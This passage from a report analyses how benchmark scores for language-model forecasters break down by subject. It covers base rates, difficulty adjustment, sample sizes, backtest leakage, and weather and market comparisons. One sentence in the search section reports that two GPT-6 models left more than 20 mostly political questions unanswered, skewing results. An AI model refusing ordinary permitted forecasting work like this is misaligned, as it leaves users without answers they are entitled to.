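The language model's error on temperature is half that of the seasonal average but a quarter larger than the weather model's, which gives a score of −0.25 against the latter. Good Judgment points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do it. Diplomacy has no equivalent of a weather model. Comparing the −0.25 for temperature with the 0.11 for diplomacy would therefore suggest that language models are worse at weather, when they were only measured against a much stronger benchmark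 there.

A fair comparison measures a model against the same kind of reference forecast on social and physical questions. If the reference is the base rate for each kind of question, the comparison shows how much the model knows beyond simple frequencies. Finding a weakness specific to models requires comparing them with the best available alternative, such as human forecasts. But that alternative has to be about equally strong on both kinds of question, and nobody knows how close the best human forecast of a ceasefire comes to the best possible one. It is sensible to make both comparisons and distrust any conclusion that only one of them supports.

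How large a gap looks also depends on the measure. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.06 on one kind of question, where the best alternative scores 0.04, and 0.22 on another, where the best alternative scores 0.20. The gap is 0.02 both times, but the model's skill scores are −0.50 and −0.10. On the Brier Index, which stretches differences at high accuracy, the model is behind by 4.5 points on the first kind and 2.2 on the second. Questions about rare events tend to have low Brier scores, so skill scores and index points make gaps on them look larger.

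### Thresholds, deadlines and formats

Question writers can make a question easier or harder by changing its threshold. Paleka and colleagues list the templates behind ForecastBench's dataset questions, including two about conflict and protest. One asks whether a country will have more of an event, such as riots, in the 30 days before a date than its monthly average over the past year. The other adds one to that average and asks whether the count will be more than ten times the result. For a country that averages four riots a month, the first threshold is four and the second is 50. Both questions use the same country, month and data, but the first may be close to even odds, while the answer to the second is almost always No.

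A longer deadline can make a question easier or harder. The temperature template asks whether a French weather station will record a higher daily average on the resolution date than on the day forecasts are due. In January, a deadline 180 days away falls in July, so Yes is nearly certain. The question is much harder when the deadline is a week away, and also when it is exactly a year away, unless the day forecasts are due is unusually warm or cold. For a template that asks whether a swimmer will still hold a world record, more time makes the answer less certain. Average accuracy across deadlines therefore depends on which deadlines have passed. Good Judgment noted in April 2026 that ForecastBench's resolved questions were mostly those with short deadlines.

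Subject and format are also correlated. Paleka and colleagues report that in the original ForecastBench question bank, 3,220 of the 3,353 questions labelled "Security & Defense" came from the conflict templates. All 335 labelled "Politics & Governance" came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Of the 297 questions on health and biology, 215 came from Wikipedia, where the only medical template asks whether a vaccine for a given disease will exist by a given date. A model could score very well on "biology" by knowing that vaccines take years. Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each source, so the actual rounds are less lopsided than the bank, but subject is still tied to source. They also had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, assign the subject labels.

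A gap in accuracy between politics and security in such a table could therefore come from differences between hand-written and templated questions. It could also come from the information supplied, since entrants on the main leaderboard see a crowd forecast for market questions but only the latest figure for a data series. Accuracy can also differ between numeric and yes-or-no questions, as FutureEval's results by format suggested. The best way to limit these effects is to compare subjects within a single source and format.

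### Adjusting for difficulty

ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions, so it adjusts each Brier score for the question's difficulty. On market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09, which is 0.05 worse than the market.

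Dataset questions have no market price, so Bastani and colleagues estimate their difficulty with a "two-way fixed effects" model. It treats each score as the sum of a number for the forecaster and a number for the question. For example:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.10 | did not answer |
| Forecaster B | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Forecaster C | did not answer | 0.20 |

B did 0.04 worse than A on the first question and 0.04 worse than C on the second. A and C therefore count as equal, even though they never answered the same question and C's raw score is twice A's. Long chains of such comparisons connect the superforecasters of 2024 to the systems of 2026.

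Metaculus takes a simpler approach and compares forecasts only with others on the same question. According to its *Scores FAQ*, a peer score is in effect the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against everyone else on the question. If three people give 80%, 70% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are +30.2, +10.1 and −40.3. The peer scores on any question add up to zero.

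Both methods suit their purpose of ranking forecasters. In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, rankings by the difficulty-adjusted score correlated with the true ranking at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores (reported in Dominus (2026), *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's market questions).

Peer scores are a poor way to compare subjects because they add up to zero on every question. In a tournament with only bots, the average bot would score zero on both weather and politics, even if all of them were terrible at politics. The fixed-effects adjustment has nearly the same problem. If every model does badly on a question, the calculation attributes their low scores to the question's difficulty. It can show that one model is relatively better at politics than another, but because most entrants are models, it mostly removes any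 weakness they all share. Peer scores also depend on which forecasters answer each question. If strong human forecasters choose the political questions and skip the weather ones, a bot's peer score on politics falls even though its forecasts are no worse.

The market-based adjustment does have an outside reference, but it compares subjects fairly only if markets are about equally good in all of them. In this invented case they are not:

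| Brier score | Elections | Obscure science |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Market price | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Model | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Model minus market | +0.02 | −0.02 |

The model is 0.03 behind the best possible forecast on both elections and science. After the adjustment, it seems bad at elections and good at science because few people bet on obscure science questions, which makes the market price a poor forecast there.

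Dominus found a distortion of this kind in the real data. Over 423,396 forecasts, when the market's Brier score was 0.10 higher, the average entrant's was only about 0.067 higher. Entrants therefore compare better with the market on questions that the market finds hard. Sorting the questions by price shows the same pattern. The average entrant's score relative to the market varies by 0.035 between near-certain and highly uncertain questions, which is twice the superforecasters' margin over the market. Among the 90 strongest entrants, it varies by 0.013. After adjustment, forecasters will therefore look somewhat better on a subject with mostly uncertain questions than on one with mostly near-certain questions.

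Difficulty-adjusted scores from different dates aren't directly comparable. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of its market questions back to each adjusted score to make it resemble an ordinary Brier score. That average rose by 37% between April and August 2026, and the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though they had made no new forecasts.

### How many questions are enough?

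Scores on single questions vary a lot. A forecast of 10% usually scores 0.01, but scores 0.81 if the event happens. With a standard deviation of about 0.25 per question, which is a reasonable round figure, the standard error of an average is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of questions:

| Questions per subject | Standard error of each average | 95% margin for the difference between two subjects |
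|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | ±0.14 |
| 100 | 0.025 | ±0.07 |
| 400 | 0.0125 | ±0.035 |
| 2,500 | 0.005 | ±0.014 |

The gap between superforecasters and the best model in October 2025 was 0.02. A study would need about 2,450 questions in each of two subjects to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between them. Most tables that report accuracy by subject have far fewer, so a finding of "no significant difference" in them is very weak evidence that accuracy is the same.

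Scoring a model and a reference on the same questions makes the difference between them much less noisy, because a surprising outcome worsens both scores. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.10 per question, about 390 questions per subject are enough to detect a change of 0.02 in it from one subject to another. The superforecasters' margin over the market price had an even smaller standard deviation, roughly 0.065 per question, judging from the interval Dominus gives for 57 questions.

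These calculations treat the questions as independent, which they often aren't. Twenty-five questions about one war may all depend on whether a single ceasefire holds. If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the 25 questions provide as much information as about four independent ones (25 ÷ (1 + 24 × 0.2) = 4.3), and the standard error rises from 0.05 to 0.12. Physical questions can have the same problem, since one heatwave can determine the answers for dozens of French weather stations. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament.

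Correlation between questions also favours bold forecasts. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss that decides whether every later toss favours heads or tails by two to one. A forecaster who says 50% throughout is right to do so, but over many tosses, whoever guessed the hidden toss correctly will nearly always score better. An election can affect a year of political questions in the same way, so the model that ranks first on politics may simply have assumed the right winner.

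Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and comparing every pair among ten subjects takes 45 tests. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entrants against the market price. Two were significantly better when tested alone, but chance would have produced about two among the 90 entrants that were not clearly worse than the market. None was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. A difference between subjects deserves much more trust if someone predicted it before looking at the scores.

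### Leakage in backtests

Backtests offer thousands of questions, which would solve the sample size problem. Their weakness is leakage, where information from after the chosen forecast date reaches the forecaster.

Sometimes the fact that a question is in the test set can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is being backtested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is No, because the question could only have been resolved by then if she had died. Questions written afterwards from news reports have another flaw, because news mostly covers things that happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on one such set without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

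Search engines can leak information from after a cutoff date even with a date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) audited Google results for 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, a page directly gave the answer. One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, and the filter let through a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions with such leaks, a model scored about 0.11 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones, where lower is better. The clean pages gave no improvement over having no pages.

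A model may also remember the outcome from training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) works out how much this helps. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, a model would have given 30% to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the score drops by three quarters, to 0.12. If the original forecast had been 95%, the score could barely have improved. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the original score, so leakage helps most on surprising events that the training text covered well.

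Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same documents, with the outcomes left in for one copy and removed for the other. With 64 documents per question, leaving the outcomes in improved Brier scores by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The improvement on the hardest fifth was about thirteen times as large, though smaller than the formula predicts.

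Leakage could therefore distort a comparison between subjects. Wars, coups and market crashes are surprising and heavily reported, whereas few people write about the temperature at a provincial weather station, so a backtest might hide a weakness on strategic questions. The bias could also go the other way if a search finds the temperature table that settles a question. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, come closest to a test by subject. They chose three tasks that they expected to differ in sensitivity to leakage: ranking shares by return (the most sensitive), predicting basketball salaries, and predicting court cases (the least). Blocking later information reduced accuracy most where models relied on it most. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule for reflexive questions.

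The usual check for memorisation compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work, because models legitimately have more information about the months near their cutoff. Four of five leading models failed the check on questions they could not have memorised. Better safeguards exist against leaks through search. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a date filter, a second model that looks for leaks, date limits on data tools, and a block on the websites that resolve the questions.

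### A checklist for tables by subject

1. Find out whether the forecasts were live. In a backtest, be most suspicious of good scores on surprising, famous events.
2. Look up the share of Yes answers in each subject and calculate b(1 − b). If the table gives only raw Brier scores and no base rates, ignore its ranking of subjects.
3. Identify the reference forecast for each subject. A weather model and a historical average are not equivalent opponents.
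4. Read five actual questions from each subject. They quickly reveal differences in threshold, deadline, format and supplied information.
5. For adjusted or peer scores, check who else is in the pool. A pool made up of models can't reveal a weakness that all models share.
6. Count separate events as well as questions. Forty questions about one election may be worth only a handful.
7. Look for a confidence interval on the difference between subjects. It can't be replaced by noting that one subject's result is significant and another's is not.
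8. Ask how many subjects the analysts compared, and whether they named the interesting one in advance.

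## What do benchmark scores show when they are split by subject?

Published tables differ on which subjects language models forecast best. In the most recent one, weather ranks second to last of nine subjects. In another, weather is the best subject for two of six models, while geopolitics is the best for Claude Opus 4.1 and the worst for Claude Opus 4.6. Small samples, uneven base rates and reference forecasts of unequal strength explain much of the difference. Some patterns hold despite these problems, but they don't include a clear drop in accuracy on questions about people who respond to each other.

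### Health first, weather near last

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, on 287 yes-or-no questions. Their benchmark, FABench, is a backtest in which every question has a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The models could search only news pages captured before that date and web pages that another language model had screened for later information. Without search, the best model had a Brier Index of 55, only five points better than always answering 50%, so the models don't seem to have memorised the outcomes.

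A fixed rule sets the threshold for questions about regular releases. A company's earnings have to beat the midpoint of its own guidance, or last year's figure if it gave none. A weather reading has to exceed the reading for the same month of 2025 or the official normal, and a film has to open better than its predecessor. The remaining questions are about one-off events, such as drug approvals and elections, or are taken from Polymarket.

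With search, the five best models scored between 57 and 58 overall. The average over all eight was lowest on culture and weather and highest on health, with the other six subjects in between:

| Subject | Questions | Resolved Yes | Brier Index for always giving the base rate | Average Brier Index of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 24 | 62% | 52 | 63.2 |
| Weather | 13 | 69% | 54 | 49.8 |
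| Culture | 16 | 69% | 54 | 49.1 |

The contrast is sharper after allowing for the base rate, with average skill scores of roughly 0.4 for health and −0.2 for both weather and culture. Nobody could have known in advance that 69% of the weather questions would resolve Yes, but the models didn't beat a constant forecast of 50% either.

The samples are tiny, though. The averages for weather and health correspond to Brier scores of about 0.25 and 0.14. If scores on single questions vary as much as usual, the 95% margin on that difference is about ±0.17, larger than the difference itself. Averaging over eight models does little to narrow the margin, because models tend to miss the same questions. All thirteen weather questions also start from the same day, so one unusual summer could have determined the outcomes of several.

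Even at face value, these results don't separate social subjects from physical ones. Many of the health questions are about whether an announced event, such as a drug approval, will happen as planned, so the answers depend on companies and regulators. The finance questions are also mixed, covering the earnings of 45 companies and the prices of 20 market instruments. The subjects of most interest here also lack a market price for comparison. The leading models did about as well as the market on 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, but none of the 33 questions that Wang and colleagues took directly from Polymarket was about weather or geopolitics.

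### Earlier tests, with base rates missing

Three earlier tests also report scores by subject:

- Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 334 Metaculus questions from July to September 2024, each with up to 30 news summaries.
- Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, sampled 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and gave six models nothing but the question. The scores below cover the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025.
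- Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 prediction-market questions from the first half of 2025, with 25 in each of six subjects.

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better), with the number of questions in brackets. The steps are approximate positions on the scale from 1 (the outcome does not react to expectations) to 4 (expectations set the outcome).

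| Subject | Step | o3, in Lu | Four Claude models, in Li and colleagues | GPT-5 without news, in Karkar and Chopra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather or environment | 1 | 0.19 (16) | 0.12–0.17 (115) | |
| Health and biology | 1–3 | 0.09 (31) | | |
| Science or technology | 1–3 | 0.15 (45) | 0.16–0.19 (95) | 0.24 (25) |
| Politics | 3 | 0.12 (112) | 0.17–0.22 (64) | 0.21 (25) |
| Geopolitics | 3 | | 0.10–0.23 (34) | 0.14 (25) |
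| Sports | 3 | 0.16 (32) | 0.20–0.21 (243) | 0.28 (25) |
| Arts or entertainment | 3 | 0.17 (16) | 0.04–0.16 (14) | 0.24 (25) |
| Economics or finance | 2–4 | 0.14 (82) | 0.10–0.22 (14) | 0.26 (25) |
| Cryptocurrency | 4 | | 0.16–0.18 (178) | |

No column rises steadily from step 1 to step 4. Weather or environment is o3's worst subject in one test and one of Claude's better subjects in another. Geopolitics looks easy for GPT-5 and most of the Claude models.

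These scores are hard to interpret because none comes with a base rate for its subject. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.123 on Polymarket's weather questions. If 15% of them resolved Yes, always answering 15% would have scored 0.128, and the model barely improved on that. If half of them did, 0.123 would be a very good result. Li and colleagues do give a base rate for all subjects together. It scored about 0.216, while the four Claude models, all from 2025 and working without search, scored 0.183 to 0.192, for skill scores of only 0.11 to 0.15.

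The range of scores for geopolitics is a reason to be cautious about small categories. On the same 34 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the later Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. A subject can't be inherently easy for language models if one version does best on it and another does worst. Some models could also have remembered outcomes from their training data. Questions count as new if they resolved after June 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026.

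The same study gives evidence that models share their mistakes. On the newer questions, the squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75. When several models do badly on a subject, their agreement is therefore much weaker confirmation than it looks.

Lu found a pattern that seems more consistent, with eleven of the twelve models doing better on politics than on economics. Ten of the twelve also did better on politics in a separate set of 130 questions from late 2024. If models were especially weak on strategic questions, we would expect the opposite. But some of the economics questions were set up in a way that made them close to coin flips. One asked whether Tesla would close at $230 or more on 30 September 2024, when the share had closed at $230.29 about two weeks earlier. Others split one inflation figure into several ranges, so a single surprise affects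 several scores.

Lu's study is also the only one of the three with expert forecasts by subject, which could reveal a gap specific to models. Metaculus's paid experts answered 157 of the questions, and Lu concludes that they were far ahead, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for o3. But the experts' score is a median over questions, which ignores how bad the worst misses were, while o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.1573, which is worse than o3's. It covers fewer questions, so it doesn't prove that o3 was better, but these numbers don't support the experts' claimed lead.

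The expert scores by subject are also medians, so subtracting them from the models' scores would be meaningless, but their order is still informative. The experts' median score was 0.017 on politics, 0.031 on economics and 0.063 on environment, the same order as o3's. This would be expected if some subjects had harder questions for everyone, although the experts answered only 15 questions on the environment.

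### A probable scoring error

Some of the scores in Karkar and Chopra look impossible. On geopolitics, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40, much worse than always saying 50%. With 25 questions, 88% means 22 right and 3 wrong. If a model gives its answer a probability of at least 50%, a right answer costs at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1:

- Highest possible average: (22 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) ÷ 25 = 0.34

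The likely cause is the answer format. The models had to answer Yes or No and then give a confidence between 0 and 1. The scoring formula uses that confidence as the probability of Yes, and the method section includes no conversion for No answers. A model that correctly answers No with 85% confidence would then get (0.85 − 0)² = 0.72 instead of 0.02.

The paper's examples suggest that models followed the instruction in different ways. One answered No with a confidence of 0.34, which makes sense as a 34% probability of Yes. Another answered No with 0.85, which only makes sense as confidence in No. If the same formula scored both, it scored one of them incorrectly. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the prompt, and the scoring code might show something else.

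GPT-5's scores show no sign of the problem. Its score of 0.14 on geopolitics is consistent with its 84% accuracy there, and it scored 0.26 on finance and 0.28 on sports. But the base rate could still explain the good geopolitics result. If 4 of the 25 geopolitics questions resolved Yes, answering No every time would also be right 84% of the time, and forecasting a 16% chance of Yes every time would score 0.13.

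### Searching helps least with contests

Accuracy on a subject depends partly on what a model can find out. Wang and colleagues ran each model with and without search, so their results show how much research adds to each subject. The comparison is within one subject at a time, which makes it less sensitive to base rates than a ranking of subjects:

| Subject | Step | Questions | Average change in Brier Index from searching |
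|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 2–3 | 27 | +6.3 |
| Culture | 3 | 16 | +5.4 |
| Weather | 1 | 13 | +4.3 |
| Finance | 2–4 | 77 | +4.3 |
| Health | 2–3 | 24 | +4.0 |
| Economy | 2–3 | 65 | +2.7 |
| Politics | 3 | 33 | +2.1 |
| Sports | 3 | 17 | +0.6 |
| Geopolitics | 3 | 15 | −0.7 |

The three subjects at the bottom all consist largely of contests between people who respond to each other. When the models could search only the archive of older news, they lost even more on geopolitics (2.3 points). Kimi K3 gained more from searching overall than any other model, but it lost 4.8 points on geopolitics with full search.

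The study's explanation is that news about open conflicts before the forecast date consists mostly of commentary and competing predictions, while news about finance and the economy contains more facts that settle the question. For example, one question asked whether the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate at 2.50% on 16 July. Without search, the models put the probability of a hold at 60% to 83%, based on a long run of unchanged rates. Search returned reports of a split vote on the bank's committee, the governor's guidance and rising inflation, and every model then lowered its probability to 30% or less. The bank raised the rate.

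A case in Karkar and Chopra shows the opposite. The question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, the model correctly answered No, but it switched to Yes when given headlines from April and May that called such a rise "likely". Trusting recent coverage can help a model forecast central bank decisions, because central banks want people to anticipate them. It can hurt forecasts about a trade dispute, where governments may make threats that they never carry out.

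In the older test, with ten news snippets per question, accuracy on finance rose for all four models, while accuracy on geopolitics fell for three and stayed the same for GPT-5. Accuracy on sports rose for three of the four, and results on politics were mixed. Only the geopolitics result also appears in the newer test, and it rests on 40 questions across both tests.

This result is the closest any of the tables by subject comes to showing a weakness on strategic questions. It doesn't establish one, because nobody measured how much human experts gain from reading the same news. If coverage of a conflict is mostly speculation, experts may gain as little from it as models do. FABench also includes an error that humans shared. The models gave Disney's live-action *Moana* a 72% to 99% chance of opening above $56.6 million, in line with the industry's expectations, but it opened at $43.1 million,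 below every published forecast.

Question selection can also distort results on search. Hindcast, a backtest built from Polymarket questions, keeps only those where Reddit posts from before the close strongly support the side that later won. Wang and colleagues point out that this favours questions whose answers are already in the archive, and that sports and trading make up about half of the set. A model could score well on a subject in Hindcast because Reddit users had worked out the answers. Refusals also distort results. In two of FABench's four search settings, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol each left more than 20 questions unanswered, most of them political.

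### Temperatures, share prices and conflict in one benchmark

ForecastBench's dataset questions come closest to asking the same thing about physical and social events. Its questions about economic indicators have the same form as those about French temperatures. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether the euro short-term interest rate will have increased by a given date.

The original results from 2024 separate only dataset questions from market questions. Karger and colleagues report that, without access to crowd forecasts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.020 behind the superforecasters on dataset questions (0.138 against 0.118) and 0.059 behind on market questions (0.133 against 0.074). Both groups mix physical and social events, and the market figures are based on only 76 forecasts by each forecaster, so the larger gap on market questions does not establish a weakness on questions that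 call for judgement about people.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares several forecasters by data source, including its own system, Cassi's system and a baseline that uses no language model. All of them performed at chance on share prices, because daily price changes are close to a random walk, and all struggled with economic indicators for similar reasons. They did well on conflict events and Wikipedia questions, which the paper attributes to extreme base rates that made these questions easy.

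For temperature questions, the system replaces its language model with a simple program that estimates the probability from the most similar cases in the temperature record. The developers did this because they found that the language model struggled with seasonal data. They presumably wanted to use the language model wherever it helped, so their choice is fairly good evidence of a weakness at step 1, at least compared with a simple statistical method.

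Raw scores by source would put conflict near the top and share prices at the bottom. After allowing for base rates and for what anyone could have known, the conflict result is unimpressive and the share-price result isn't a failure. Of the five sources, temperatures are the only one where a simple method is known to beat a language model.

### How a less accurate model can improve a forecast

Another way to allow for the reference is to ask what a model adds to it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that a model can improve a forecast more accurate than its own if the two make different mistakes.

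Suppose a market gives an event a probability of g, a language model gives it f, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The market's error is e = g − y, and the model's disagreement with the market is d = f − g. A combined forecast that moves a fraction w of the way from the market to the model has an error of e + wd. Squaring this and averaging over many questions gives its Brier score:

- Combined score = average of e² + 2w × average of (d × e) + w² × average of d²

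The first part is the market's own score. The last part is never negative, so the combination can only be better if the middle part is negative. With a positive w, this happens when the model tends to be below the market where the market is too high, and above it where the market is too low. The best weight and the resulting improvement are:

- Best w = −average of (d × e) ÷ average of d²
- Improvement = (average of d × e)² ÷ average of d²

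Here is an invented example with two events:

| | Market | Model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that did not happen | 60% | 20% | 46% |
| An event that happened | 80% | 30% | 63% |
| Brier score | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.176 |

The model is worse than the market overall. But if the combined forecast gives the model only part of the weight, its large correction on the first event helps more than its error on the second hurts. The average of d × e is −0.07 and the average of d² is 0.205, so the best weight on the model is 0.34 and the improvement is 0.024.

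If the average of d × e is zero, the model's disagreements are unrelated to the market's errors, and the best weight on the model's forecast is zero. If the average is positive, the best weight is negative, so the combined forecast should move away from the model's. A forecaster can't see the outcomes in advance and has to estimate the weight from earlier questions.

Tiwari and colleagues applied this to 4,974 resolved questions with four fairly small models from OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama families. The models couldn't search for information and didn't see the existing forecast. For each source of questions, the method learns its weights from questions that had already resolved. When a source has few of these, the method relies more on the weights for all sources together.

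The best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts at 0.0757. But adding the four models to those forecasts lowered the score to 0.0732, an improvement of 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On 1,173 later questions set aside for a final check, the improvement was 0.0023, close to the original 0.0025. This result is encouraging but doesn't confirm the first, because its interval of −0.0004 to 0.0049 includes zero.

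### Where models add something

The same study breaks the improvement down by source. For the five data series, the existing forecast is an average of standard statistical methods, such as assuming that the latest value will stay the same. For the other sources, it is a market price or a crowd forecast.

| Source | Step | Questions | Existing forecast's Brier score | Improvement from adding models | Interval excludes zero? |
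|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | 1 | 78 | 0.150 | 0.1% | No |
| Wikipedia | 1–3 | 61 | 0.141 | 3.1% | No |
| Economic indicators | 2–4 | 214 | 0.168 | 4.7% | Yes |
| Conflict events | 3 | 72 | 0.155 | 3.8% | No |
| Share prices | 4 | 95 | 0.242 | 0.1% | No |
| Polymarket | Mixed | 1,904 | 0.060 | 0.6% | No |
| Manifold | Mixed | 1,037 | 0.073 | 5.1% | Yes |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | Mixed | 912 | 0.058 | 5.2% | Yes |
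| INFER, a crowd forecasting platform | Mixed | 601 | 0.072 | 6.7% | Yes |

The models added almost nothing to the existing forecasts for share prices and temperatures, the two ends of the scale, probably for different reasons. The share price forecast scored close to 0.25, the score of a coin flip, and there was little for anyone to add. The temperature forecast scored 0.150, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the models had no useful information that the statistical methods had missed.

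The models seem to have contributed most in between, where records exist but don't settle the question. The estimates suggest they were more useful for conflict than for temperatures, the opposite of what one would expect if language models were especially poor at anticipating people. The evidence is thin, because the interval for conflict runs from slightly below zero to about 8%. These models were also far weaker than the best ones of 2026, and they worked without news.

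The strength of the existing forecast matters at least as much as the subject. Tiwari and colleagues sorted 4,454 market and crowd questions by number of participants or trading volume. On average, the combined forecast moved about 20% of the way towards the models in the quarter with the lowest participation, but only 3% in the quarter with the highest. In a separate test on later questions, the improvement fell from 0.0020 in the lowest group to 0.0001 in the highest. Forecasts with high participation probably already reflect most of the information the models could add, although participation doesn't directly measure accuracy and wasn't randomly assigned.

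This fits the earlier example of elections and obscure science, where thin trading made the market price a weaker reference. Showing the models the existing forecast causes a related problem. In a further experiment, the models moved towards it, and the improvement available from combining their forecasts with it fell by about half. ForecastBench's market questions have this problem too, since entrants on the main leaderboard see the crowd forecast.

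### Comparing steps 2 and 3

Share prices are close to unpredictable for every forecaster in these tests, and this is the only clear feature of the four-step scale after allowing for base rates and references. The statistical forecasts show no trend from step 1 to step 3, with scores between 0.14 and 0.17 for temperatures, Wikipedia questions, economic indicators and conflict events.

The data are poor for the most informative comparison, between steps 2 and 3. Economic indicators are the best stand-in for step 2, but they include interest rates and other financial series that depend on expectations. Conflict events are the best stand-in for step 3, but there are only 72 questions about them. Adding models improved the forecasts by 4.7% for economic indicators and 3.8% for conflict events, and the intervals allow a difference of several points in either direction. Neither figure involves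 a human expert, so even a precise difference would show only where models add to simple statistics, not whether a person who knows the region would add more.

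## How well do models predict weather, natural hazards and experiments?

Expectations cannot change tomorrow's temperature, the date of the next earthquake or the yield of a chemical reaction. Language models still trail specialised systems on weather, which suggests that their main weakness is not in anticipating people. On laboratory results, they are sometimes ahead of human experts and sometimes about level. They are also about as good as experts at predicting how people respond in survey experiments, where the subjects never see the forecast. Human behaviour alone therefore does not seem to be the obstacle, although experiments also differ from wars and markets in other ways.

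### Why weather forecasts fade after about two weeks

The weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow. If a forecast starts with an error of 0.25°C that doubles every two days, the error is 1°C after four days and 4°C after eight, which is close to the difference between two randomly chosen days at the same time of year. Halving the initial error would extend the useful forecast by only two days.

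On this account, better measurements could still extend forecasts without limit. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that they can't, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. In a simplified version of his argument, an error in small eddies takes some time to spoil the forecast for eddies twice as large, and each step down in size takes only about 63% as long as the one above it. If the top step, to the size of whole weather systems, takes five days, the total is:

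- 5 + (5 × 0.63) + (5 × 0.63²) + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

However tiny the eddy where the error starts, it reaches the large weather systems within about two weeks.

The exact limit is in dispute. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) puts it at more than twice the traditional figure. But the title of *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) suggests that AI weather models may not reproduce the "butterfly effect", the rapid growth of tiny errors. If errors grow too slowly in a model, the atmosphere will look more predictable than it is.

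### What a language model adds to a published forecast

The best AI weather systems are specialised models, not language models. They learn from decades of past weather to calculate the next grid of temperatures, pressures and winds from the current one. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run one, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since 2025. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), an early system called FourCastNet matched ECMWF's physics-based model on large-scale patterns at short range, and broader gains have been reported for the later Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast and Aurora. The survey found no language model agent that matches these systems in numerical prediction. One study cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes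 better than specialised AI does.

A language model with a search tool can look up their forecasts instead of competing with them, but it then has to turn a temperature into a probability. Suppose the published forecast for tomorrow's high is 84.5°F, with a typical error of 2.7°F, and the question is whether the high, rounded to the nearest degree, will be either 84 or 85°F. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance is only about 29%, although the forecast lies in the middle of the range. A model that treats the published figure as nearly certain will give poor probabilities even when the published forecast is excellent.

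Models can also misread weather data. *AFDBench* (2026) used 7,732 discussions from 13 US National Weather Service offices to test whether models could write the discussions that forecasters publish with their forecasts. General-purpose language models wrote generic prose that was unfaithful to the supplied data. A model trained for the task did better, including for two offices left out of its training data.

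### Betting on tomorrow's temperature

Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on future events, offers daily contracts on the next day's high in several cities. Each contract covers a narrow range, such as 82–83°F, and pays $1 if the high falls inside it. Together, the prices imply a forecast. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared that forecast with public ones on 7,590 city-days in seven cities:

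| Forecast, late morning of the day before | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| Kalshi market | 2.44°F |
| National Blend of Models, the best public product | 2.70°F |
| Official National Weather Service forecast | 2.83°F |
| ECMWF forecast, corrected for local bias | 3.31°F |

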